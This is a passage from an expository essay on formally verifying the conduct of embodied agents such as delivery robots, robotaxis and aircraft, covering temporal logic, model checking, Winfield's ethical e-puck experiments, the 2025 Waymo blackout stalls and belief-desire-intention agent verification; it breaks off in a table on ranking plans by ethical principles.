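# Verifying the conduct of embodied agents whose behaviour depends on their environment and on other agents

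## Agents, environments and formal verification

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts on the physical world through a body and chooses its own actions. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and assistive robots in hospitals. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, as a system that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device. A chatbot is not an embodied agent because it has no body. A robot with a fixed, hand-written program is one if the program chooses actions in response to sensor data, although the policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025) also includes learning in its definition.

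People who build embodied agents, license them or share pavements with them want assurance that the agents will follow certain rules. Formal verification provides the strictest assurance, a mathematical or logical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Computer scientists developed it for programs and chip designs. An embodied agent is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on its program, its surroundings and the other agents around it, and its builder controls only the program.

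### The agent and what surrounds it

Take a robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. Its *internal state* is everything stored inside it: the program, the learned parameters of its vision software, its memory, its beliefs about where it is and who is nearby, and its current goal. Its *environment* is everything outside it that affects what it senses or the results of its actions, such as the floor, the lighting, the doors and a nurse with a trolley.

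The nurse is also a *peer*, meaning another agent, human or artificial, that acts in the same environment. A second delivery robot would also be a peer. Peers are part of each other's environments. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) make this point about teams of robots in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*.

*Conduct* is what an agent does in the world over time, including the effects of its actions, as opposed to what it intends. If a robot brakes to let a nurse pass but slides on a wet floor and hits a trolley, the collision counts as bad conduct even though the robot's intention was fine.

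### Three lines of mathematics

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use three formulas to describe any number of agents in one environment. The state of the environment at time step t is x(t), and the agents are numbered 1 to n.

oᵢ(t) = obsᵢ(x(t))

Agent i's observation at step t is a function of the state of the world at that step. The function may lose information. If a person behind a curtain makes no difference to the camera image, the robot cannot tell from that image whether the person is there.

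aᵢ(t) = αᵢ(oᵢ(1), …, oᵢ(t))

The action of agent i is a function αᵢ, usually called the agent's policy, of everything it has observed so far. A real machine keeps a memory, which Hosseini and colleagues call the hidden state, rather than its whole past. At each step it uses its current observation and memory to produce an action and an updated memory. The agent's internal state enters the model only through this rule.

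x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a₁(t), …, aₙ(t))

The function τ takes the present state of the world and all the agents' actions and gives the set of possible next states. The actual next state is one of these (∈ means "is one of"). τ gives a set because the same actions in the same state can have different results. For example, a robot's wheels may grip or slip. The set does not include probabilities, so a proof has to cover every state in it, however unlikely.

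The new state then produces new observations, which produce new actions, and this cycle, the *closed loop*, repeats at each time step. The result is one possible history of the system, called a path or an execution. Other starting states, or other choices from the sets that τ yields, give other paths. The modeller can treat a human peer as one of the n agents, with a policy that somebody has to guess, or include the person's possible actions in the outcomes that τ allows.

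### A robot with four states

Suppose the delivery robot has to pass through a single doorway, and only four situations matter. Its program's only rule is to drive if the camera shows an empty doorway and otherwise wait.

| State | Situation | Robot's action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | robot in front of an empty doorway | drive | delivered, contact |
| blocked | robot in front of the doorway, a person in it | wait | blocked, clear |
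| contact | robot and person collide in the doorway | wait | contact |
| delivered | robot on the ward with the medicine | wait | delivered |

The robot may start in *clear* or in *blocked*. *Contact* can follow *clear* because somebody may step into the doorway after the robot starts moving. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of structure, a transition system, as the classical model in the field. A transition system consists of states, actions, the possible moves between states, a set of starting states, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state.

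A *specification* is the precise statement of the property that is to be verified. Specifications for agents have to speak about time, and ordinary logic has no means of doing so. *Temporal logic* adds them. Its two most useful operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. The formula □p is true at a given step if p holds then and at every later step. The formula ◇p is true if p holds then or at some later step. For the delivery robot, two specifications suggest themselves:

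□ ¬contact (always, no contact)

◇ delivered (eventually, delivered)

The operators also nest. In an example by Manganaris and colleagues, a robot in an office building has to visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. "Again and again" is written as □◇ ("always eventually"), which means that at every moment, another visit lies ahead.

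Hosseini and colleagues build their specifications from the environment's state alone, though they note that the agents' memories would be easy to add. A specification in this style therefore constrains the agents' conduct, and a requirement on their beliefs or intentions would need formulas about their internal state.

### Safety and liveness

The robot's specification □ ¬contact is a *safety* property (something will not happen), and its specification ◇ delivered is a *liveness* property (something must happen). Lamport (1977) introduced this distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

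In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) precisely defined the difference between safety and liveness properties. They treat a property as a set of executions, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Any execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every unfinished execution has some continuation that satisfies it, so a robot that has waited at the doorway for a year has not yet violated "eventually delivered". Adding a deadline, as in "delivered within ten minutes", turns the requirement into a safety property, because it is violated once the deadline passes without a delivery. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

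Specifications normally need both. A post in the newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. That is right for a program on its own, but only roughly right for a body among other agents, because in the third formula what happens next depends on everybody's actions. For example, somebody may drive into a car that has stopped dead in a fast lane, even if the car has done nothing since stopping.

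### Model checking

*Model checking* automatically verifies whether a property holds on every possible execution of a model, and returns a counterexample if it does not. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), reduces the problem to deciding whether a temporal formula is true at a given state of a finite model. A system satisfies a specification only if the formula holds on every path from every starting state.

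The robot example is small enough to check by hand. Checking □ ¬contact means starting from the initial states, *clear* and *blocked*, and adding every state that can follow until no new ones appear. *Clear* can lead to *delivered* or to *contact*, so the bad state is reachable and the property fails. The *counterexample* is the path from *clear* to *contact*, in which the robot sees an empty doorway and sets off, and someone steps in. Clarke writes in the lecture that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples, because a designer can use them to find the fault.

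If the hospital fits a gate that keeps people out of the doorway while the robot crosses, *contact* disappears from the first row of the model's table, though the robot's program stays the same. The search now finds only *clear*, *blocked* and *delivered*, which proves □ ¬contact. The model has infinitely many paths, because the robot can wait at the doorway for any number of steps, but searching these three states covers them all.

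The liveness property ◇ delivered still fails. The checker finds a path that stays in *blocked* forever and never reaches *delivered*, which happens if somebody stands in the doorway and never leaves. The designer can rule this out by assuming □◇ ¬blocked, which means that the doorway keeps becoming free. Under that assumption, every path passes from *blocked* to *clear* and on to *delivered*, so the property holds.

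Industrial models are far larger. Clarke and colleagues estimate that the basic method, which stores states one by one, can handle about a million states. More compact representations can handle vastly more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built from large language models, finds that temporal logic is still the dominant specification language and model checking the most common technique. It also describes two extensions that suit physical machines. Signal temporal logic works on continuous quantities such as distance and speed, and measures by how much a property holds or fails. Probabilistic logics replace "on every path" with "with probability at least p". Agents whose policy is a neural network need their own algorithms, but these still check whether the model satisfies the specification.

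### Proof and test

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen inputs and observing what happens. It can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, because an untried input may cause one.

Katoen (2007), in *Introduction Lecture #1 of Model Checking*, describes three small programs that share a number x, which starts at 0. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. A model checker found that x can fall to −1, although anyone reading the programs one at a time would probably conclude that x always stays between 0 and 200, because each program checks x before changing it. The error occurs when x is 200 and the subtracting program has checked that x is above 0, but the resetting program sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens. A tester would have to hit on that exact order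 of events to find the error. Lamport had pointed out thirty years earlier that when several processes run side by side, the number of possible orders is so large that exhaustive testing is impossible.

Each trial in a physical test takes robot or simulation time, and a person or an automated system has to judge whether it succeeded. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, report that on FailBench, a benchmark for judging robot manipulation, the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

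A proof avoids these difficulties because it is about a model rather than the physical world. The checker examined a table with four rows, so the result applies to the hospital only if the gate works, the camera never mistakes a person for an empty doorway, and no situation missing from the table matters. Katoen writes that any model-based verification is only as good as the model, and concludes that testing remains an essential complement because it exercises the actual system. How good models of the physical world can be is disputed.

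The specification can also be wrong, and a proof that the system meets it will still be valid. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the system does what it is needed to do. Mistakes in the specification are common. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot trials in which, in about a quarter of cases, either the robot's instruction left out a success condition or a formal criterion contradicted the instruction.

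### Ethical constraints

An *ethical constraint* is a requirement on conduct that comes from a moral, social or legal norm, as opposed to the task. "Bring the medicine to the ward" is the task. Here are two constraints that a care robot might have to respect on the way:

- It never records video in a bathroom while a person is inside: □ (person in bathroom → ¬recording).
- Whenever it finds someone who has fallen, it eventually calls for help: □ (person fallen → ◇ help called).

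The bathroom rule is a safety property and the rule about falls is a liveness property, so both have the same logical form as ordinary engineering requirements. The difficult part is translating the norm into a formula. Li, Schmitt and colleagues point out that a careful driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, and this would violate a formula that forbids crossing outright.

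Even with a good formula, researchers disagree about what to verify against it. Some verify only the agent's choices, asking whether it picks an acceptable action given what it believes. Others include a model of the environment in the proof, because the constraint concerns what happens in the world. Researchers most concerned with interaction verify the whole group of agents as one system. Others verify each agent separately, under rules that all the agents share, and combine the results. Still others check the running system against the specification while it operates, because no model made beforehand will contain everything the system encounters.

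## Why an agent's internal state does not settle its conduct

Researchers disagree about what to verify because the same program can satisfy a constraint in one environment but violate it in another, or when other agents are present. If the program alone determined conduct, a builder would need to inspect the program only once. The idea that conduct also depends on an agent's surroundings is older than driverless cars, and its two classic statements concern an insect and some toy vehicles.

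### An ant on a beach and two toy vehicles

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of a book first published in 1969, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. The ant climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops to exchange information with another ant and carries on. Drawn on paper, its path is an irregular zigzag. Simon attributes this to "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant". The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with obstacles as it meets them. Simon suggests that a machine of the same size, with a few rules for slopes and obstacles, might behave much like the ant.

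Simon considered a different creature on the same beach. For verification, it matters more that the same ant will leave a different track on a different beach. Someone who knew all the ant's rules but had no map of either beach could not predict either track.

Simon went on to make the bolder claim that the same is true of human beings. To defend it, he counted a person's memory as part of the environment, whereas a robot's memory is plainly part of its internal state. The argument about robots requires only that the ant's track dep
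end on the beach as well as on the ant.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point with imaginary machines in the 1984 book *Vehicles*. Vehicle 2a has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side. A lamp to the left makes the left motor run faster, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Vehicle 2b is the same except that the wires cross. University of Sussex teaching notes on the book describe what the two vehicles do:

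| | Lamp straight ahead | Lamp to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2a (straight wires) | drives forward and may hit it | turns away from it |
| Vehicle 2b (crossed wires) | drives directly towards it | turns towards it and speeds up |

Suppose a vehicle must never hit the lamp. Vehicle 2a satisfies this constraint when the lamp is off to one side but may violate it when the lamp is directly ahead, even though its wiring is the same. The wiring also matters, as the right-hand column shows, so an inspector needs to know both the wiring and the lamp's position to determine whether the vehicle will hit the lamp.

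Braitenberg joked that an onlooker would call vehicle 2a a coward and vehicle 2b aggressive, although "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". Yet when a lamp is directly ahead, both drive straight at it. The Sussex notes add that some of the later vehicles, whose motors speed up and then slow down as the light grows stronger, are impossible to predict without running them, which means placing them in a particular environment. According to the notes, the early vehicles also get stuck easily in corners, a fault that tests in a round room would not reveal.

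### A robot that rescues other robots

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that, unlike Braitenberg's vehicles, had an ethical rule and other agents around it. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot, A, had to reach a goal on the far side of a square "hole" that existed only in software. Other e-pucks represented humans who were about to fall in.

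A has what the researchers call a *consequence engine*, a simulator of itself and its surroundings that runs alongside its ordinary controller. Twice a second the engine tries out about thirty possible moves, simulates each one ten seconds ahead, and scores the danger to A and to anyone else nearby. In the paper's worked example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. With a human walking towards the hole, four possible moves score as follows:

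| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the ethical rule, A takes a move that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever A does. Otherwise, A takes the move least dangerous for the human. Here, A moves ahead and right, into a collision, because every other move leaves the human in the hole.

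The robot that played the human, H, had a much simpler program. It drove straight ahead, turning away from any obstacle its infra-red sensors detected. It could not detect the hole.

Winfield and colleagues ran three trials in which agent A had the same starting position and goal. In the first, A was alone, and it went round a hole and reached its goal every time. In the second, a "human", H, was heading for the hole. A left its path, drove up to H, and then went on to the goal, and H turned away from the hole in every run. In the third, a second "human", H2, started at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of the two in about 58% and both in 9%.

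Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A rescued one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A had enough time to save one robot in those 14 runs, but the videos showed it start towards one, turn almost at once towards the other, and run out of time to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of which rescue it has begun, so when both robots are in equal danger, nothing holds A to its first choice. The successes came from small chance differences in timing. If one robot happened to set off slightly earlier, the engine detected that danger first, and A was already on its way when the engine detected the second.

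The researchers deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, on the grounds that ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom to save. A's dithering is therefore partly the result of a gap in its program. But the gap made no difference in the first two trials, and anyone who had tested A with only one human at a time would have recorded a perfect score.

Even that perfect score depended on H's program. A came close enough to trigger H's infra-red sensors, and H swerved without being pushed or blocked. The paper describes the swerve as "Braitenberg style avoidance", so the rescue depended as much on a descendant of Vehicle 2a as on A. A's simulator did not model this reaction, because it assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its present speed. A moved towards H because its scoring favoured moves towards any robot in danger. If a peer instead swerved towards the hole or sped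 up when something approached, the same manoeuvre could become a failed rescue or a push. Winfield and colleagues did not test such a peer, but nothing in A's program rules one out.

### The decision rule in isolation and in a grid

Thirty-three runs are a small sample, so a 95% confidence interval around 58% extends from roughly 41% to 73%. A proof would cover every case, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) sought one in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rebuilt the consequence engine as a separate program that their model checker could run directly.

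The rebuilt engine filters the available moves by one actor at a time, in order of priority. Let A be the set of moves, and let S(h, a) be the total severity of the outcomes that the simulator predicts for actor h if the robot makes move a. The engine first keeps the moves that are best for humans:

A₁ = { a ∈ A : S(human, a) ≤ S(human, b) for every b ∈ A }

From those it keeps the moves that are best for the robot:

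A₂ = { a ∈ A₁ : S(robot, a) ≤ S(robot, b) for every b ∈ A₁ }

The robot then picks from A₂ the move that brings it closest to its goal.

In one test, Dennis and colleagues ran the engine without an environment and gave it four abstract moves. Each move might or might not lead to each of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. The model checker went through all 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations of these sixteen yes-or-no facts. It proved that the engine selects a move that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other move.

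This follows from the scores. If a fall counts 10 and a collision 4, a selected move that includes a human's fall scores at least 10 for humans. Every alternative must then also score at least 10, which a collision alone cannot do. The checker similarly proved that the engine selects a move that drops the robot into the hole only if each alternative drops the robot in too, drops a human in, or involves a human in a collision.

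These theorems are about the simulator's predictions, so they still hold if it predicts that a human will be safe and the human then falls. They also do not cover the engine that drove the e-pucks, which added up weighted scores instead of filtering the moves in order.

The researchers also put the rebuilt engine into a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls, because a human can be next to the hole on the far side from the robot, where the robot's only straight path to them runs through the hole. Every move the robot can make then leaves the human to fall, even though the engine does exactly what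 the proof about the engine in isolation guarantees.

A weaker property did hold. Whenever the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall. Dennis and colleagues had not expected to prove this for both humans, since the robot should have to abandon one if both were in danger at once. It held because the layout happened to put the hole between the robot and the second human whenever both were in danger, so the robot never had a safe path to both.

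The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, but the second fell with probability 0.71875 because of the robot's first move. The robot could not tell that the humans were in danger until they had taken at least one step. It therefore began by heading to the far corner, the closest safe point to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. This move came from an ordinary navigation preference outside the ethical component, and it determined which human was at risk. According to Dennis and colleagues, the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally suitable squares.

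The two sets of results look very different side by side:

| Outcome with two humans | Physical robots, 33 runs | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| neither falls | 9% | 28% |
| one falls | 48% | 72% |
| both fall | 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid. Its robot reaches any square in a single step, so it cannot lose time by turning back and forth, the behaviour that caused the double failures in the arena. The humans also moved differently. In the arena they drove steadily towards the hole, and small variations in starting time and direction decided who was saved, whereas in the grid a coin toss decided each step. The engines differed as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surroundings, and neither column is a good estimate of the other. No one could have predicted either column from the 65,536-case proof alone.

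### Robotaxis in company

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, met a harmless version of the problem in 2024. It had programmed its cars to sound the horn when another car reversed towards them at low speed, and they began honking at each other in a company car park at four in the morning. In the city, the reversing car usually belonged to somebody else, but in the car park it was another Waymo with the same program. Waymo told CBS News that the feature "has been working great in the city" and that it had not expected the situation to come up so often in its own car parks.

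A more serious case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from remote staff before crossing and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

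Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

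Cars that need help from remote staff wait in a queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each moving car sends one request every 20 minutes and that the staff can answer 30 a minute. Six hundred moving cars send 30 requests a minute, so the staff just keep up. With 800 cars, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and stopped cars accumulate until 200 are waiting and only 600 are moving. Each car follows the same rule in both situations, so inspecting a single car would not reveal the threshold. The real figures are not public. Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car at a hearing in March 2026, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

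The authority also reports that, as a result, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found the road blocked. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, according to its filing.

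Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered lost communications a possible cause of the stops. That may explain some of them, but the connection cannot have failed everywhere, because a surge of requests reached the staff. Smith also pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody has to move particular cars first, which is difficult in a system that treats every car as independent.

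The case is imperfect evidence because the account of the cause comes from Waymo, which had an interest in how the regulator saw it. Waymo also says that not all of the 1,593 stops had to do with dark signals, and the power cut would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. Still, the same cars with the same confirmation rule coped with dark signals in the early afternoon and failed in the evening, when too many of them needed help at once. Waymo's remedies fit that explanation. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and it can mark a whole district as blacked out so that the cars there ask less often. Both provide information about the rest of the city that a single car at a junction did not have.

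### Would a complete internal description be enough?

One objection is that all these inspections were incomplete. Someone who knew everything about the internal workings of robot A, including its lack of a tie-breaker, could have foreseen the dithering, and someone who knew as much about those of a Waymo could have seen that it might wait indefinitely for an answer.

Both statements are true but conditional. A will dither if two robots come into danger at nearly the same moment, and the car will wait if no answer comes. In the notation of Hosseini and colleagues, a complete internal description gives the policy αᵢ, which determines what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. The sequence that occurs depends on the state of the world, x(t), which changes according to τ and the actions of all the agents. The internal description therefore does not determine which inputs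 the agent will receive or what its responses will bring about.

Checking every possible input works very well for constraints that restrict only what the robot itself does. A care robot whose program never switches on the camera obeys the rule against filming in bathrooms in any building. The 65,536-case proof is equally strong because it covers every combination of predictions that the engine could receive in that test. But most constraints that people care about concern effects, such as whether anybody falls or an ambulance has to wait. A proof of such a constraint will nearly always fail if it has to cover every conceivable world, because in some of them the hole lies between the robot and the human. To get a proof, the inspector has to exclude some worlds, and a statement of which worlds remain is an environment model.

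Listing the expected inputs in advance is no easier. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, which are spreading to more than fifteen American cities, keep running into situations they are not prepared for. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) describes how, over the 2026 holiday, Waymos in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The other agents that a car encounters also change. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (October 2026) discusses a bystander's video of a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. A complete description of any one of those cars would not include the programs of the other two.

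A complete internal description of a robot like A would include its model of its surroundings, and so its predictions about its environment and its peers. An inspector could read those predictions but could not tell from them alone whether they were correct. A's simulator predicted that H would drive straight on, but H swerved. The error did little harm in the arena, because the engine corrected its picture twice a second and the swerve was in H's favour. Judging whether a prediction is good enough requires checking it against the world, and simulated and physical robots often differ in ways that matter.

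One can accept all of this and still hold that an agent should be judged only on its choices, given what it believed at the time. On that view, the isolated proof by Dennis and colleagues already verified the right thing, and the human's fall in the grid was not a failure of the engine.

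## Verifying the agent's choices, given what it believes

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose judging an agent's choices by what it believes. They want to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, and they leave the real effects of its choices out of the proof. If the robot still does harm, the fault lies outside the agent's deliberate choices. The agent may have had false beliefs about the world, the robot's body may have failed to carry out the decision, or something unforeseeable may have happened.

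One of their two reasons is practical. Nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, add that assumptions tend to be hidden in a detailed model. A proof that a robot never hits anyone might depend on dozens of guesses about friction, sensor noise and how people walk, buried in code where users and even the modellers may overlook them. A proof about choices needs no such model, and any assumption about the world can be added later as a separate formula that anyone can read.

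The other reason to verify choices is that it lets us distinguish accidental from deliberate harm by a robot, as we do when we judge people. Fisher and colleagues count a person's behaviour as safe if the person considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest decision they can. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a van may do the same damage as one who aims at the child, but we judge the two drivers differently. Fisher and colleagues expect the public to care whether a robot causes harm by accident or deliberately, and they point out that few safeguards would protect anyone from a robot that set out to do harm.

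Regulators who certify an aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, because nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions. Engineers can build an agent whose intentions are stored in a data structure that other software can read. They can then prove that the agent will try to keep the aircraft safe, instead of assuming it. This may be the strongest argument for verifying an agent's choices, because the standard is achievable and still higher than the one human operators meet.

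### From the robot to the formula

The method starts from an architecture that many aircraft, satellites and robots share. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors and motors. Above it, a control layer handles continuous movement, as an autopilot does. At the top, a separate decision-maker picks the destination and steps in again only if a fault or something unexpected occurs. Fisher and colleagues want physical tests for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control layer, and formal verification for the decision-maker.

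This division makes the proof feasible. An autopilot deals with speeds and angles that can take infinitely many values, whereas the decision-maker usually needs only yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold.

The next step is to write the decision-maker as a *belief-desire-intention agent*. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Fisher and colleagues use Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. In one of their examples, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record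 the belief that it has eaten. Anyone reading the plan can see why the agent went to the shop. However, the agent comes to believe that it has eaten because the plan adds that belief, whether or not it actually ate.

A model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) then explores everything the program can do. It runs the agent's own code on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any choice point and try another branch. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends belief-desire-intention agents for a robot's high-level decisions, partly because the checker examines the code the robot will run and does so beforehand, without slowing the robot down.

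AJPF's search represents the world only as perceptions. Engineers work out which ones the program can react to, and the search branches on every combination of them. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* illustrates this with a robot that has two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. Two of the four combinations of obstacle and path include an obstacle, and the checker confirms that the robot tries to stop in both. In the notation of Hosseini and colleagues, the checker tests the policy αᵢ on every sequence of observations and leaves out τ, the function that describes how the world responds.

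Many of those sequences could never occur in reality. A successful proof is still valid, because a property that holds for all sequences also holds for the real ones. But each extra yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations, and an impossible sequence can make a proof fail. Engineers can then exclude that sequence with an explicit assumption.

The last ingredient is a specification about the agent's mind. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues define five operators for this purpose, which engineers can combine with "always" and "eventually":

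| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan to achieve it |
| A f | the last action to change the environment was the agent's action f |
| P f | f holds in the environment in which the program runs, for example a simulation |

The checker evaluates B f ("the agent believes f") against the agent's belief store. A safety property □ ¬bad becomes □ B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening), and a liveness property ◇ good becomes ◇ B good.

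Fisher and colleagues sum up what they want from an agent in one formula:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □ ¬I φ

The left side means that the agent believes achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, and the right side means that it never intends φ. For example, if φ is "cross the doorway now" and the hospital robot believes that crossing now will end in a collision, it must not intend to cross.

A robot that has no beliefs about consequences satisfies the formula automatically. The formula is also a principle that engineers cannot enter directly into the checker. In the specification language that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe, B applies only to a single fact, such as "an obstacle is near", and not to a conditional about the future. Engineers therefore have to write more specific formulas for each application.

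### An aircraft and a satellite

For an unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues took three of the "Rules of the Air", the British regulations that tell pilots how to behave towards other traffic. They wrote a Gwendolen agent to fly the aircraft, simulated its sensors, its navigation system and an air traffic controller, and verified one formula for each rule:

| Rule | Formula that AJPF verified |
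|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right. | □ (B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise. | □ ((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
| An aircraft does not taxi without permission. | □ (B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

Every fact in the right-hand column is preceded by the belief operator B. If the agent mishears the controller and wrongly believes that it has clearance, it taxis without permission and still satisfies the third formula. Fisher and colleagues consider this verdict correct, because a pilot who misheard would have made an honest mistake.

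Translating the rules also makes engineers notice how the rules interact. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome should turn right under one rule and left under another. Fisher and colleagues avoid the conflict by reading "changeHeading" as a turn made for navigation, which excludes evasive turns. They report that this kind of verification can expose inconsistencies in the regulations.

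Their satellite shows more clearly what the method gives up. It has to keep to a particular path around the Earth, so the natural specification is □ B on_path. No one can prove this, because gas venting from a broken fuel line may push the satellite off its path at any time. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide the requirement. The satellite has to notice that it has left the path, which is a matter for whoever analyses the sensors. Once it has noticed, it has to try to return, and this they could prove about the agent:

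□ (B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇ I on_path)

After a leak, for example, the agent switches valves to bring in another fuel line and then requests a new route. The proof guarantees that the satellite will always try to get back, but not that it will succeed.

Proving stronger conclusions requires assumptions about the rest of the satellite. Suppose that whenever the agent starts the path-planning software, it eventually believes that it has reached the path, and that whenever it starts the maintenance software while on the path, it continues to believe that it is there. Control engineers can support such assumptions with their own mathematics. Under these assumptions, AJPF proves that the agent eventually believes that it is on its path and never stops believing it. If the thrusters may break beyond repair, a weaker result still holds, namely that the agent either eventually reaches that lasting belief or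 informs ground control of a problem.

The exercise also exposed real faults. When a message asked the satellite to move elsewhere while it was still recovering from a leak, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. The researchers discovered this because a proof failed. This kind of mistake lies entirely in the decision-making, so a better model of space would not have revealed it.

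### Ranking plans by the principles they violate

Regulations do not cover everything, and a good pilot will break one to save a life. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to such cases. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) had described a first version, a modified form of Gwendolen called Ethan. In normal flight, an Ethan agent uses ordinary plans, which its designers assume to be ethical. When no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried them all without success, it requests new plans from a route planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles that the plan may violate.

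Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles and a ranking of how bad it is to violate each, with ties allowed. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, harming people ranks as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property.

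To compare two plans, the agent ignores the principles that both violate and looks at the worst one that remains on each side. The plan with the graver violation loses. If the two are equally grave, the plan that violates more principles loses. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* applies this to an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, with a crewed aircraft crossing ahead and a member of the airport staff standing to the right. Higher numbers mean graver violations:

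| Plan | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
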